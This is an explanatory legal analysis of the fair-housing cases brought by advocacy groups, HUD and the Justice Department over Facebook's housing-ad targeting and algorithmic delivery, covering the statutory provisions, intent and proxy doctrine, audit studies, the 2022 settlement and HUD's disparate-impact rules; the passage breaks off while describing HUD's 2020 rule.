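# The legal case against Facebook's housing-ad delivery under the Fair Housing Act

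## What was Facebook accused of, and how does the Fair Housing Act reach an advertising platform?

The Fair Housing Act of 1968 is a US federal law against discrimination in selling, renting and advertising homes. It covers discrimination based on race, color, religion, sex, disability, national origin and familial status, which roughly means having children under 18 at home or expecting one. Between 2018 and 2022, fair-housing groups, the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) and the Department of Justice each accused Facebook, now called Meta, of breaking this law through its advertising system. The government settled its case in June 2022. No court decided whether the accusations were true or whether the Act applied to Facebook's conduct.

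### How a housing ad finds its viewers

HUD's *Charge of Discrimination* of March 2019 describes two stages in how Facebook shows an ad. In the targeting stage, the advertiser uses Facebook's tools to define an eligible audience, the users who could be shown the ad. In the delivery stage, Facebook picks the actual audience, the users within that pool who are shown it. If a landlord has a small budget and an eligible audience of a million people, the ad will reach only a fraction of them, and Facebook chooses which of them see it.

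Facebook chooses which ad to show a user by auction. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Complaint* (2022), it scores every ad for which the user is eligible and shows the one with the highest total. The score combines the advertiser's bid, Facebook's rating of the ad's quality, and an "estimated action rate", a prediction of how likely the user is to click on the ad or otherwise respond. Machine-learning models, which the department called personalization algorithms, make this prediction. Two people in the same eligible audience can therefore have very different chances of seeing the same apartment ad.

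The department alleged discrimination at three points in this process. One was trait-based targeting, in which advertisers use Facebook's menus to include or exclude users by listed traits. Until 2019, a housing advertiser could click a toggle to show an ad only to men, or exclude "Moms of grade school kids" or users to whom Facebook had assigned an African American "multicultural affinity". HUD's investigators tried such exclusions and received no warning. Facebook said the affinity label tracked a user's interest in a culture, not the user's ethnicity. The department replied by citing Facebook's own marketing, including a 2016 panel at which an executive said the system "knows who is in the African American demographic".

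With the Lookalike Audience tool, the advertiser supplies a "source audience", such as its 100 best customers, and Facebook finds a much larger group of users who resemble them. The department alleged that until 2019 Facebook used sex and religion, among other things, to judge resemblance for housing ads. The replacement, Special Ad Audience, dropped those inputs, but the department alleged that its results still correlated with sex.

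The accusation about ad delivery is the most novel because it doesn't require the advertiser to have any preference. The department alleged that Facebook gave its personalization algorithms data containing protected characteristics or proxies for them (information tied closely enough to a characteristic to stand in for it), and that the algorithms then steered some housing ads toward white users and away from Black users.

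The department alleged two kinds of discrimination for each practice. Disparate treatment means intentionally treating a person differently because of a protected characteristic. Disparate impact means unjustified harm to a protected group from a practice that appears neutral, regardless of intent.

### From targeting to delivery

On October 28, 2016, the investigative newsroom ProPublica reported that advertisers could use Facebook's ad-targeting menus to hide housing ads from users with Black, Hispanic and other "ethnic affinities". Six days later, an employee of the National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA), a federation of fair-housing groups, placed an ad for a fictitious apartment and excluded African Americans and Hispanics from its audience. Facebook approved the ad, and it ran for three days, according to the NFHA's *First Amended Complaint* (2018). That November, Facebook promised to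 disable ethnic-affinity marketing for housing ads. A year later, ProPublica bought dozens of rental ads that excluded groups including African Americans, Jews and Spanish speakers, and Facebook approved them all.

NFHA and three local groups sued Facebook in federal court in New York in March 2018. Facebook had removed the explicit race exclusions by the time the groups gathered most of their evidence, so their test ads focused on sex and family status. Between December 14, 2017 and February 23, 2018, Facebook accepted 40 ads from the groups that excluded users on one or both of those grounds, in Washington, New York, Miami, San Antonio and elsewhere. Approval took between a minute and about an hour. The apartments were fictitious, and the testers took the ads down after approval. The ads are therefore good evidence of what Facebook's tools allowed, but they don't show how often real landlords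 used the tools that way.

In NFHA's account, Facebook's algorithms mostly carried out a choice that a landlord had made, although the groups also challenged the Lookalike tool. HUD filed its own administrative complaint on August 13, 2018. It went further than NFHA, alleging in the charge that followed on March 28, 2019 that Facebook "alone, not the advertiser" determined the actual audience. HUD argued that a landlord who wanted to reach everyone could not, because the system generally would not deliver an ad to users it rated as unlikely to respond.

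The next day, March 29, the New York court entered the settlement of NFHA's suit. Facebook agreed to remove housing advertisers' access to targeting options that described protected groups or related to them, and to rebuild the Lookalike tool. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Settlement Agreement* (2022) records that Facebook also began putting active housing ads in a library that anyone could search, so people whom a landlord had excluded could look for the ads there. The NFHA settlement left one part of HUD's charge unaddressed because it did not require Facebook to change how it delivered ads.

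On April 16, 2019, Facebook chose to have the charge heard in federal court instead of before HUD's administrative judges. The Justice Department normally has 30 days to sue after that choice, but the department and Facebook agreed to extend the deadline and negotiated for more than three years. The department filed its complaint and the settlement together on June 21, 2022.

### The provisions

The core claims all rely on one section of the Act, 42 U.S.C. 3604. Its subsections forbid different things, and the three main filings did not all rely on the same ones.

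| Provision | What it forbids | National Fair Housing Alliance, 2018 | HUD, 2019 | U.S. Department of Justice, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3604(a); 3604(f)(1) for disability | Making a home unavailable because of a protected characteristic | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 3604(b); 3604(f)(2) for disability | Discriminating in the terms, conditions or services of a sale or rental | No | Yes | No |
| 3604(c) | Making or publishing a housing ad that indicates a discriminatory preference | Yes | Yes | Yes |
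| 3604(d) | Representing, because of a protected characteristic, that an available home is not available | Yes | No | Yes |

NFHA also brought a claim under section 3606, which forbids excluding people from real-estate listing and brokerage services. The government did not bring that claim.

Sections 3604(a) and (f) have the broadest language. Besides refusals to sell or rent, they cover anyone who "otherwise" makes a home unavailable. The government argued that people who never learn of a vacancy cannot apply for it. An obvious objection is that an unseen ad does not take an apartment off the market, and the person who missed it may find the same listing elsewhere. NFHA responded that exclusion used to be harder, because unwanted tenants might still see a landlord's sign or newspaper notice, whereas people outside a targeted ad's audience have no sign that it exists.

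Section 3604(b) appears only in HUD's charge. HUD pleaded it in a single sentence, without identifying the rental term or service at issue. The only difference in terms that HUD described in detail was price. Facebook charged advertisers more to reach some users than others, and allegedly set those prices partly by sex and by proxies for other characteristics. But that is more clearly a term of buying advertising than of renting a home. The Justice Department gave no reason for leaving out 3604(b) in 2022, but it left out the pricing theory too. HUD's regulation 24 C.F.R. 100.75(c)(4) forbids both refusing to publish housing ads and "requiring different charges" for them on protected grounds. HUD had invoked both prohibitions, but the department quoted only the one on refusing to publish.

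Section 3604(d) was written to address conduct such as an agent telling a Black couple that an apartment is gone when it is still available. Applying it to Facebook relies on another HUD regulation, 24 C.F.R. 100.80(b)(4), which covers limiting information about suitably priced homes "by word or conduct". Withholding an ad is conduct that limits information. But the statute itself covers representations made to a person, and a user who receives no ad has received no representation, so the claim depends on whether the regulation can extend the statute's text this far.

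That leaves 3604(c), the Act's advertising provision and the natural basis for a case about ads. A claim under it faces two objections, one about Facebook's status and the other about what the ads communicate.

### The objection that Facebook is not a housing provider

Facebook moved to dismiss NFHA's suit in 2018. It claimed immunity under Section 230, the federal law that shields websites from liability for other people's content, and argued that it neither sells nor rents homes. It also argued that 3604(a) and (f) do not cover claims about advertising, citing *Housing Opportunities Made Equal v. Cincinnati Enquirer*, a 1990 Ohio decision that an appeals court affirmed the next year. The U.S. Department of Justice responded with its *Statement of Interest of the United States of America* (2018), a brief supporting the fair-housing groups.

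The government had the stronger argument on advertising. Section 3604(c) applies to anyone who makes, prints or publishes a discriminatory ad, or causes someone else to do so, and it doesn't require the publisher to own property. The department cited *United States v. Hunter* (1972), in which a federal appeals court held that Congress meant the ban to cover newspapers and any other publishing medium. In *Ragin v. New York Times* (1991), the appeals court whose rulings bind New York's federal courts rejected "the model of the obtuse publisher" who cannot recognize a discriminatory ad. In *United States v. Space Hunters* (2005), the same court applied 3604(c) to a company that only compiled room listings and referred tenants to landlords. Facebook's role as an intermediary looks much like that company's.

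These precedents offer less support on 3604(a), because the department cited all three for the reach of 3604(c). To argue that withholding an ad makes a home "unavailable", the department pointed to the statute's wording and criticized the case Facebook relied on, *Cincinnati Enquirer*. The criticism was fair, because the trial court in that case had disposed of 3604(a) in a footnote, observing that neither side had briefed it and that the plaintiff had not even argued that it applied. That footnote is thin support for a general rule that advertising falls outside the provision. But its weakness does not establish the opposite rule, and the department's brief cited no decision holding that selective advertising alone violates 3604(a). NFHA's suit then settled, leaving the question unresolved.

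### Can a neutral ad "indicate" a preference?

The text of 3604(c) poses a harder problem. It forbids an ad that "indicates any preference, limitation, or discrimination". In *Ragin* the court asked what the ad would convey to an "ordinary reader", whatever the advertiser intended. That test suits an ad that says "no children", or one whose photographs suggest that only white tenants are welcome. It suits a Facebook ad much less well. The wording of "two-bedroom apartment, near the park, available May 1", for example, indicates no preference. Users who receive the ad cannot tell who did not, and users outside the audience never see it.

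The U.S. Department of Justice responded by focusing on how an ad is distributed rather than on its words. HUD's regulation 24 C.F.R. 100.75(c)(3), issued in 1989, defines discriminatory advertising to include "selecting media or locations" so as to deny parts of the housing market information on protected grounds. To explain the regulation, the department quoted a HUD statement from 1980, nine years before the regulation was issued, that a violation occurs when an advertiser "determines the manner for advertising because of the race" or other protected trait of the people who do or do not receive a publication. Two trial-court rulings that Facebook itself had cited also supported the department's position. In *Guevara v. UMH Properties* (2014), for instance, a Tennessee federal court let a claim proceed on the allegation that a company had advertised only in Spanish-language outlets.

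This argument seems persuasive for trait-based targeting. A landlord who ticks a box to exclude mothers has expressed a preference about tenants to Facebook, which then carries out that preference when it publishes the ad. The preference may never reach an ordinary reader, but it is recorded and controls who sees the ad. *Ragin* also supports this argument, since the court found no sign that Congress meant to exempt subtle methods of indicating a preference.

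Delivery is harder to challenge. If the landlord asks to reach everyone within 15 miles and the personalization algorithms send the ad mostly to white users, the landlord has not selected a medium because of race, and HUD's 1980 explanation is about what "the advertiser" decides. The government has to argue that Facebook selects the "location", meaning each user's feed, and that a skewed distribution can indicate a preference nobody stated. The regulation can be read that way, but that reading is harder to reconcile with the statute's verb. If a court applied the verb strictly, the challenge to delivery would have to rest mainly on 3604(a), which in Facebook's view does not cover advertising at all.

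### The settlement and its expiry

In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Joint Motion for Approval* (2022), which both sides signed, Facebook denied all the allegations and disputed that the Act applied to the conduct described. Judge John Koeltl approved the agreement on June 27, 2022. To do so, he had to find the terms fair, reasonable and compatible with the public interest, but he did not have to decide which side was right.

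Facebook paid a civil penalty of $115,054, the maximum under the Act and about 32 seconds of its 2021 advertising revenue of $114.9 billion. The changes to its ad system mattered more. Facebook had to stop offering Special Ad Audience for housing ads by the end of 2022. Cormican (2022) announced in *Updating Special Ad Audiences for housing, employment, credit advertisers* that the company would also drop the tool for job and credit ads, which the settlement did not require. Facebook also had to keep its 2019 limits on housing advertisers' targeting options and give the government 30 days to object before adding any new one. It agreed to build a Variance Reduction System for ad delivery, which would bring the audience that actually saw a housing ad closer to the eligible audience by sex and estimated race or ethnicity.

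The agreement was set to lapse at the end of 2022, returning both sides to their earlier legal positions, unless they agreed on targets for that system. They agreed after a short extension, and the U.S. Department of Justice (2023) told the court in a letter that the new end date was June 27, 2026. An outside reviewer, the consulting firm Guidehouse, checked Facebook's results against the targets. The U.S. Department of Justice's case page, *United States v. Meta Platforms*, lists five of the firm's reports, the last updated in December 2024.

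That page dates from January 2025, so it doesn't show whether the two sides extended the agreement or let it lapse in June 2026, or whether Facebook kept the delivery system running. A copy of Facebook's help page held by ConductAtlas, which tracks such pages, still lists age, gender, postal code, exclusions and lookalike audiences as limited or unavailable for housing ads. The copy dates from after a change Facebook made in January 2025, but it may predate the settlement's expiry.

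Facebook's duties under the settlement agreement lasted only for the agreement's term. The U.S. Department of Justice permanently gave up its Fair Housing Act claims over the alleged conduct up to June 27, 2022, but it promised not to sue over later conduct only while the agreement was in force. Unless the parties extended that promise, the government has been free since the end of June 2026 to bring the delivery claim again over what Facebook has done since the settlement.

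## How can an algorithm's choice of audience be intentional discrimination?

Disparate treatment requires intent, which a model that predicts clicks doesn't have. The U.S. Department of Justice therefore looked for intent in Facebook's own decisions about what data to give its models and what to do about the results. It alleged that Facebook used sex, race and other protected characteristics directly as inputs, relied on proxies for them, and knew its system would sort users by these characteristics but failed to stop it.

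The usual starting point for such claims is the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Personnel Administrator of Mass. v. Feeney* (1979). Massachusetts gave veterans a lifetime preference for state jobs, and the legislature knew that most veterans were men. The Court upheld the law anyway. It found that the law sorted people by military service and was not an open or covert classification by sex. Intentional discrimination also required that legislators had chosen the preference at least partly "because of," and not merely "in spite of," its harm to women, and the Court found no evidence that they had. *Feeney* was a constitutional case, but courts commonly borrow its definition of intent for disparate-treatment claims under the Fair Housing Act.

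If the government could prove that Facebook sorted users by sex or race, directly or by proxy, it would not need to prove why Facebook did so. Proving only that Facebook knew about unequal results would leave it with the same problem as the women who challenged the Massachusetts law, because such knowledge does not by itself prove intent.

### Direct use of sex and race

In *Johnson Controls* (1991), a battery maker barred fertile women from jobs that exposed them to lead, saying it wanted to protect their future children. The U.S. Supreme Court held that the lack of a "malevolent motive" did not make the policy neutral. Federal appeals courts have applied the same rule to housing. In *Community House v. City of Boise* (2007), for example, one court found that a homeless shelter's men-only policy discriminated on its face, so the city had to justify it whatever its motive.

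This rule would favor the government if Facebook fed users' sex into models that chose who saw housing ads. Facebook could still argue that sex was one variable among thousands and made no difference to who saw a particular ad. The government would then have to show that changing only a user's recorded sex would have changed whether that user saw the ad.

HUD alleged in 2019 that Facebook considered "sex and close proxies for the other protected classes" both when building a Lookalike Audience and when delivering ads. In 2022, the Justice Department alleged that Facebook had acknowledged in 2018 and 2019 that the Lookalike tool used race, sex, religion, zip codes and membership in Facebook groups. It also alleged that Facebook acknowledged in 2018 that race and sex were variables in its personalization algorithms.

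The claim about sex is easy to believe, because people had to give their sex or preferred pronoun to open an account. The claim about race is less clear, because the complaint doesn't specify whether a race "variable" was a label Facebook stored for each user or something its models inferred. The department said Facebook knew users' race from its "massive trove" of data, and pointed to avatars, for which users pick a skin tone, and to groups with names such as "Single Black Mothers". The complaint also doesn't identify the documents or employees behind the acknowledgments. Facebook denied the allegations, and no trial tested them.

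The closest ruling on direct use is the California Court of Appeal's *Liapes v. Facebook* (2023). Samantha Liapes, a 48-year-old woman, sued because she had not received life-insurance ads that advertisers had aimed at men or younger people. California's civil rights statute generally requires intentional discrimination, and Facebook argued that its tools were neutral and at most had unequal effects. The court rejected that argument because Liapes had alleged that the Lookalike tool and the delivery algorithm expressly relied on age and gender, so they were "not facially neutral". It also said that the pursuit of profit was no excuse. The ruling supports treating direct use as intentional discrimination under state law, but it is not evidence that direct use happened, because the court had to assume that her allegations were true.

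A ruling in Washington is weaker support. The Equal Rights Center, a civil rights group, alleges that Facebook steers ads for for-profit colleges toward Black users. In its *Order Denying Defendant's Motion to Dismiss* (2025), the D.C. Superior Court called this an "archetypal" allegation under the District's human rights law and let the case proceed. In *Equal Rights Center v. Meta is the most important tech case...* (2025), Brody, who formerly led the legal team that developed the case, reads the order as accepting a disparate-treatment claim. That reading is fair, but the judge mostly restated the complaint and did not explain how an algorithm's prediction becomes a company's intent.

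### What happened when Facebook removed the inputs

Special Ad Audience, the tool that came out of the fair-housing groups' settlement, provides the best evidence on proxies. Like the Lookalike tool, it used a model to identify qualities the source audience shared and find other users who had them. The advertiser chose the new audience's size, starting at 1% of the country's population, and that group became eligible to see the ad.

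For housing, job and credit ads, the settlement barred the model from using users' age, gender, relationship status, religious views, school, political views, zip code and "interested in" profile field. The model could still use country, region, profession and field of study, and Facebook said the tool relied on "similarities in online behavior and activity". Those similarities can reveal much of the removed information. If most people on a customer list are men, the pages and professions they share will tend to be more common among men. A model that looks for people with the same pages and professions will find more men, even without data on anyone's sex.

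In *Algorithms that "Don't See Color"* (2019), Sapiezynski, Ghosh and colleagues tested how much difference the removal made. They took lists of 10,000 people from New York voter records, varied the share of men from none to all, and built a Lookalike Audience and a Special Ad Audience from each. They then ran the same plain ad for Google's search engine to both audiences and compared Facebook's reports of who saw it.

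Facebook doesn't report viewers' race or politics, so the researchers built audiences from lists of 10,000 North Carolina voters, each made up entirely of Black voters, white voters, Democrats or Republicans. They also uploaded reference lists of about 900,000 voters from each group. They then compared Facebook's estimates of audience size with and without the people on a reference list to find what share of that list the tool had picked up.

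| Source audience | What the researchers measured | Lookalike Audience | Special Ad Audience |
|---|---|---|---|
| All men | Men among those who saw the ad | Over 99% | Over 95% |
| All women | Women among those who saw the ad | 96.1% | 91.2% |
| Black voters | Share of each reference list included | 61.0% of Black list, 16.0% of white list | 62.3% of Black list, 12.3% of white list |
| White voters | Share of each reference list included | 16.9% of Black list, 42.0% of white list | 10.4% of Black list, 35.8% of white list |
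| Democrats | Share of each reference list included | 51.6% of Democrats, 31.8% of Republicans | 42.2% of Democrats, 25.8% of Republicans |
| Republicans | Share of each reference list included | 28.1% of Democrats, 50.0% of Republicans | 25.0% of Democrats, 47.0% of Republicans |

With an all-male list, removing sex as an input raised women's share of the audience from less than 1% to less than 5%. The results for age were similar. Lists of 18-to-24-year-olds produced audiences with an average age of about 22 under both tools, and lists of people over 65 produced averages between 57 and 63. Age and politics are not protected under the Fair Housing Act, but these results show that the pattern was not limited to sex.

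The race results are less certain because most people in the new audiences did not appear in the voter records. The researchers knew the race of only a small part of each audience and called the finding suggestive. Among people whose race they knew in the run shown above, the new tool's audience from the Black list included Black voters at five times the rate of white voters, compared with about four times for the old tool. But when the researchers repeated the test with 20 fresh lists for each race, the new tool's skew was slightly smaller than the old one's.

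The study shows that the new tool's audiences closely matched the sex makeup of the source list, but it does not show that Facebook kept using sex as an input. The Justice Department therefore overstated the finding when it cited the study's figures for the all-male list as showing that the tool built audiences "based, at least in part, on sex". The researchers wrote that they did not believe Facebook had built the tool incorrectly or broken the settlement.

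### From an all-male list to a landlord's customers

Few landlords have a customer list made up only of men. The all-male list was an extreme case used to test whether the model could recover a trait it had not been given, and it could. But the result doesn't show how skewed a typical housing ad was. If half of a landlord's customers were women, the tool would have had little imbalance to copy. The ad's viewers might still have been mostly men, since about 70% of viewers were men when the old tool was given a half-male list. The researchers thought this extra skew might come from the ad market or Facebook's delivery system.

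Their test with a real workforce is closer to how a business would use the tool. They generated more than 12 million possible email addresses at Facebook's own domain, and Facebook matched 11,000 of them to users. When they ran a job ad to a Special Ad Audience built from those employees, 88% of the people it reached were men, compared with 54% for an audience built from random phone numbers. An employer that built its audience this way would have asked only for more people like its staff, without selecting anyone by sex.

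For housing, race is probably a more realistic concern than sex. A landlord in a segregated area may well have a customer list that is almost entirely white, so an all-white source list is less artificial than an all-male one. But the study's evidence on race is thinner than its evidence on sex.

### When does a proxy count as the trait?

Sapiezynski, Ghosh and colleagues (2022), in the published version of the study, explain why removing inputs often fails. Other data can contain the removed information, sometimes only in combination, and a model will reconstruct it if that improves its predictions. HUD had built its 2019 charge on a similar idea. According to HUD, Facebook's own audience-analysis tool showed that the pages users liked most varied sharply by protected group. HUD said Facebook grouped people by likes unrelated to housing, then presumed that each group shared an interest,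 or a lack of interest, in housing ads. HUD concluded that Facebook's mechanisms "function just like an advertiser who intentionally targets or excludes users" by protected class.

HUD compares the model to a landlord who has decided that women should not see an apartment ad. The comparison works for the effect on a woman who never sees the ad, since she is no better off when a model, rather than a landlord, excludes her. It works less well for intent, because the model may exclude her only because people who like certain pages rarely click. To establish intent, the government would need a court to treat selecting people by those likes as selecting them by sex.

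Courts can treat a neutral-looking criterion as a proxy for a protected trait when the two are closely enough linked. In *Pacific Shores Properties v. City of Newport Beach* (2013), a Fair Housing Act case about group homes for recovering addicts, a federal appeals court explained that using such a criterion can amount to open discrimination, and gave the example of using gray hair as a proxy for age. Correlation alone isn't enough, however. In *Hazen Paper v. Biggins* (1993), the Supreme Court held that firing a worker to stop his pension from vesting was not in itself age discrimination, although years of service tend to rise with age. It would be different if the employer had used pension status as a proxy for age.

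Some of Facebook's data seems to be a close proxy for a protected trait, as gray hair is for age. Membership in "Single Black Mothers" or "Parents in Wheelchairs" comes close to identifying the trait directly, and so does the data behind the "African American" affinity label. The department said Facebook had agreed to remove group membership from the Lookalike tool for housing ads, but alleged that the personalization algorithms still received both group membership and the affinity data. The apps someone uses or the shops they visit seem more like pension status as a clue to age, because each is only weakly tied to a protected trait and has its own commercial meaning.

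A model can combine thousands of weak clues into a strong one, which courts did not have to consider in the older cases. A court that examined Facebook's inputs one at a time would find most of them acceptable, but if an all-male list produced a 95% male audience, the result would look like sorting by sex. Facebook would still have a good reply under *Feeney*. Veterans were also almost all men, but very many men, as well as women, did not qualify for the preference, and the Court took this as a sign that the law was really based on military service. The smallest Special Ad Audience in the United States contained 2.3 million people, so even if 95% of them were men, the tool excluded the great majority of American men.

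The government would answer that military service explained the Massachusetts law, while "resemblance" to an all-male list might be little more than a proxy for sex. The Court said in *Feeney* that an impact with no plausible neutral explanation would signal that the real classification was not neutral. Applying that to Facebook would require knowing how much of the model's prediction remained after removing everything that merely revealed sex. The 2019 study did not measure this.

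### Knowledge and deliberate indifference

The department alleged that in 2018 Facebook employees acknowledged that delivery would still skew by protected characteristics even if those characteristics were removed from the algorithms' inputs. According to the department, Facebook also recognized that year that its use of the personalization algorithms "involved disparate treatment" and that the delivery stage would reintroduce any bias removed from the targeting tools. If so, Facebook agreed to the main repair to its Lookalike tool knowing that it would probably fail.

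This would be powerful evidence for a jury, but it does not establish intent by itself. An employee's use of a legal term such as "disparate treatment" doesn't settle the legal question. In *Feeney* the Court accepted that inevitable harm could support a strong inference of intent, but called that inference "a working tool, not a synonym for proof". The obvious alternative explanation is that Facebook wanted more clicks. The department itself described Facebook's interests as maximizing revenue and showing relevant ads, and it did not allege that anyone at Facebook wanted Black users to miss housing ads.

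The department tried to fill this gap by alleging "deliberate indifference". In civil rights law, the phrase usually describes someone who knows that another person is discriminating, has the power to stop it and does nothing, such as a school that ignores racial harassment by its students. That fits trait-based targeting fairly well, because advertisers chose whom to exclude, while Facebook wrote the menus, approved the ads and kept approving them after news reports had exposed the practice. In *Francis v. Kings Park Manor* (2021), the appeals court that had decided *Ragin* assumed, without deciding, that such a theory could work under the Fair Housing Act. It rejected the claim because the landlord had too little control over a tenant who was racially abusing a neighbor. Facebook had far more control over its advertising menus than the landlord had over the tenant.

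The court in *Liapes* accepted a related argument, that Facebook had aided advertisers it knew were excluding women and older people. In *Does California's Anti-Discrimination Law Ban Ad Targeting?*, Goldman called the court's failure to mention *Twitter v. Taamneh* a "glaring" omission. Earlier that year, the Supreme Court had refused in *Taamneh* to hold social media companies liable for aiding terrorists who used their ordinary services. The criticism is reasonable, but Facebook allegedly did more than provide a general service that others misused, because it encouraged advertisers to narrow their audiences by sex.

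The theory fits ad delivery much less well, because there may be no other party that discriminates. California's Court of Appeal noticed a version of this problem in *Shah v. Woodbury University*, which Goldman (2025) covers in *Court Dismisses Discrimination Claims from Facebook User Who Didn't Get Wanted (?) Ads*. The plaintiff had sued an advertiser for assisting Facebook, while also alleging that Facebook's algorithm skewed audiences regardless of what the advertiser selected. The court found the two claims inconsistent. Similarly, a government that blames Facebook alone for the actual audience cannot rely on a landlord's intent. It has to argue that Facebook was indifferent to the "racially disparate impact" of its own algorithms, which sounds very much like acting "in spite of" that impact.

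### Old exclusions in new data

The department also argued that the data still reflected discrimination from before 2019. When a landlord excluded users with an African American affinity label, those users could not see or click on the ad. The personalization algorithms could later treat the missing clicks as a lack of interest and show those users fewer housing ads, again leaving them fewer chances to click. Meanwhile, users who had not been excluded would have built up a record of interest.

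This loop is plausible, but the complaint does not measure it. Its strength would depend on how often real landlords had used the exclusions and how Facebook trained its models. A model trained only on ads that people had received would have no data on an excluded user's response, rather than a record that the user ignored the ad.

*Feeney* is awkward for this argument too. The women challenging the Massachusetts law said it imported the military's history of excluding women, and the Court replied that this history was "not on trial". Facebook's position is somewhat worse than the state's, because Massachusetts had not written the military's rules, whereas Facebook had built the exclusion tools whose effects it allegedly carried forward. The argument still has firmer support as a claim about effects than as a claim about intent. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the founding case on disparate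 impact, the Supreme Court held that employers may not keep practices that "freeze" the results of earlier discrimination, even if the practices are neutral in intent (excerpted in Open Casebook's *Employment Module*).

### Facebook's best answer

Facebook's best defense is that it removed the protected traits and predicts people's interests rather than their identities. On this view, some correlation between interests and identity is unavoidable. The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE, 2023) argued in a letter criticizing *Liapes* that at Facebook's scale some incidental correlations are "likely inevitable even absent purposeful exclusions". Counting every such correlation as intent would erase the distinction between disparate treatment and disparate impact.

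Brody responds with *Henderson v. United States* (1950), in which the Supreme Court held that a railroad could not justify refusing to serve a passenger by arguing that, "on the average", people like him were served. Sapiezynski made a similar point to Gizmodo, saying that newspapers once separated job listings by race and gender, perhaps effectively, and society still decided that this was wrong. Both replies are convincing when a company uses race or sex to guess what someone wants, but less so when it predicts a woman's interest from her own clicks, because then it isn't judging her by the average woman.

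Facebook's answer therefore defeats most of the proxy argument, except where the proxies are near-explicit labels such as group names. Facebook's knowledge can still support a claim about delivery, but it is not a claim of its own. The answer does not defeat the argument that Facebook used sex or race directly. Removing sex from the Lookalike tool in 2019 could not undo its earlier use, and Facebook's description of the categories it removed covered only the tool that replaced Lookalike. The settlement did not require Facebook to remove sex or race from its personalization algorithms. If the algorithms still included those variables, and they affected who received housing ads, Facebook would have been using people's sex or race to predict their interest.

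## Did ad delivery have an unlawful disparate impact, and what did HUD's 2020 rule change?

A disparate-impact claim avoids the dispute over intent. It depends on how unequal ad delivery was and what counts as a justification. HUD has written two different tests for justification since 2013, and in January 2026 it proposed having no test.

### The delivery tests

The Department of Justice ran its main test in two adjacent towns in the Southern District of New York. More than 60% of residents in one town were African American, while more than 90% in the other were white, and house prices differed. The department placed more than 150 ads, using real, randomly selected listings for single-family homes there. The eligible audience lived near the towns but not in them. Half were Black and half were white, and the two groups were similar in income, age and sex makeup. Facebook delivered the ads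 more than 80,000 times. It disproportionately showed ads for homes in the mostly white town to white users and ads for homes in the mostly Black town to Black users.

The design is good because both sets of ads had the same eligible audience, so differences in income or in how often people use Facebook can't easily explain why the two sets reached different people. But the department gave no figure for the disparity in its complaint, calling it only "substantial and highly statistically significant". With 80,000 deliveries, a gap of just one percentage point would be statistically significant if the deliveries were independent and split evenly between the towns. The complaint therefore doesn't show that the steering was substantial.

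The department said further tests showed that users' expressed interest in living in either town did not drive the disparity. It also reported statistically significant racial disparities in neighborhoods elsewhere, after controlling for sex, age and income. It gave no figures for these tests either.

The complaint also cites outside researchers who found that Facebook was less likely to deliver a housing ad to white users if the ad pictured a Black family rather than a white one. The department did not name the researchers or give the size of the effect, so the claim is hard to check.

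The best-known published study, *Discrimination through Optimization* (Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues, 2019), discloses more about its methods. The researchers ran ads for homes to rent or buy in North Carolina, varying the type of property and how expensive it seemed but keeping the targeting the same. They built the audiences from voter records, with white voters in some media markets and Black voters in others, so they could infer the race of the people who saw each ad from Facebook's location reports. They found significant racial skew among the housing ads. The skew was larger for some job ads, with ads for lumber jobs reaching an audience that was 72% white and ads for taxi jobs reaching one that was 75% Black.

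In another experiment, the researchers made images almost completely transparent, so that they looked blank to people but software could still read them. Images stereotypically associated with one sex still skewed delivery toward that sex. Viewers couldn't have been reacting to the images, so Facebook's automated analysis of them must have contributed. This experiment concerned sex rather than race, and the housing test covered only a small set of ads in one state. Together, the two tests show that delivery can skew without the advertiser choosing it, but not how often it did so for ordinary landlords.

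### From a statistical gap to a violation

The Supreme Court confirmed in *Texas Department of Housing and Community Affairs v. Inclusive Communities Project* (2015) that the Fair Housing Act allows disparate-impact claims. A Dallas group had accused Texas of concentrating tax credits for low-income housing in mostly Black areas. The five-justice majority relied heavily on the phrase "otherwise make unavailable" in section 3604(a), which it read as referring to results. The government therefore has another reason to base its challenge to ad delivery on 3604(a) rather than on 3604(c), the advertising provision, whose wording is less clearly about results.

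The Court also limited these claims by requiring a plaintiff to identify a policy that caused the disparity. This "robust causality requirement" is meant to protect defendants from liability for disparities they did not create. Facebook could argue that white users spend more time online, or that other advertisers outbid the landlord for Black users' attention. The two-town test is a strong response because those conditions should affect both towns' ads similarly.

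HUD's 2013 rule, 24 C.F.R. 100.500, divides the case into three steps:

1. The plaintiff must prove that a practice caused, or predictably will cause, a discriminatory effect.
2. The defendant must then prove that the practice is necessary to achieve a "substantial, legitimate, nondiscriminatory" interest.
3. If the defendant succeeds, the plaintiff can still win by proving that a less discriminatory practice could serve that interest.

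The Department of Justice followed this test closely but did not cite any version of 100.500. It alleged that Facebook's delivery practices were not "necessary to achieve any substantial, legitimate, nondiscriminatory interests" and that Facebook could pursue revenue and relevance by less discriminatory means. It also borrowed the rule's definition of a discriminatory effect, which includes a practice that "creates, increases, reinforces, or perpetuates" segregated housing patterns.

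The definition matters because the steering in the two-town test affected both Black and white users. Black users may have received as many housing ads as white users overall, but for different homes, so a count of ads could miss the harm. The segregation part of the rule covers that harm because showing people homes where their own race already predominates could help keep the towns segregated.

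### HUD's 2020 rule

In August 2019, less than five months after charging Facebook, HUD proposed replacing the 2013 test. The proposal included three defenses for a company whose model had produced a disparity. The company could show that:

- the model's inputs were not close proxies for protected characteristics and that it predicted a valid objective, such as credit risk;
- a recognized third party that set industry standards had produced the model, and the company was using it as intended; or
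- a neutral expert had validated the model and found no close proxies among its inputs.

The defenses were a poor fit for Facebook, the company HUD had just accused. Facebook built its own models, so it could not blame a third party. HUD's charge alleged that those models used close proxies, which would have undermined the other two defenses. A landlord using Facebook's tools might have benefited more if a court had accepted Facebook as a body that set industry standards.

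According to HUD (2026), the proposal drew about 45,758 comments. The final rule of September 24, 2020 dropped the three defenses but made claims harder to bring in other ways. Before obtaining any internal evidence from the defendant, a plaintiff would have had to allege facts supporting five points:

1. The practice is "arbitrary, artificial, and unnecessary" to achieve a valid interest, which could include profit.
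2. It has a disproportionately adverse effect on a protected group.
3. It is the direct cause of that effect.
4. The disparity is significant.
5. The plaintiff's injury is directly related to the defendant's conduct.

The final rule also contained a broader defense for any practice intended to predict an outcome. To use it, a defendant had to show that the prediction served a valid interest and that the predicted outcome had no disparate impact on a protected group compared with similarly situated people outside it. HUD removed the definition of discriminatory effect, including its explicit reference to segregation.

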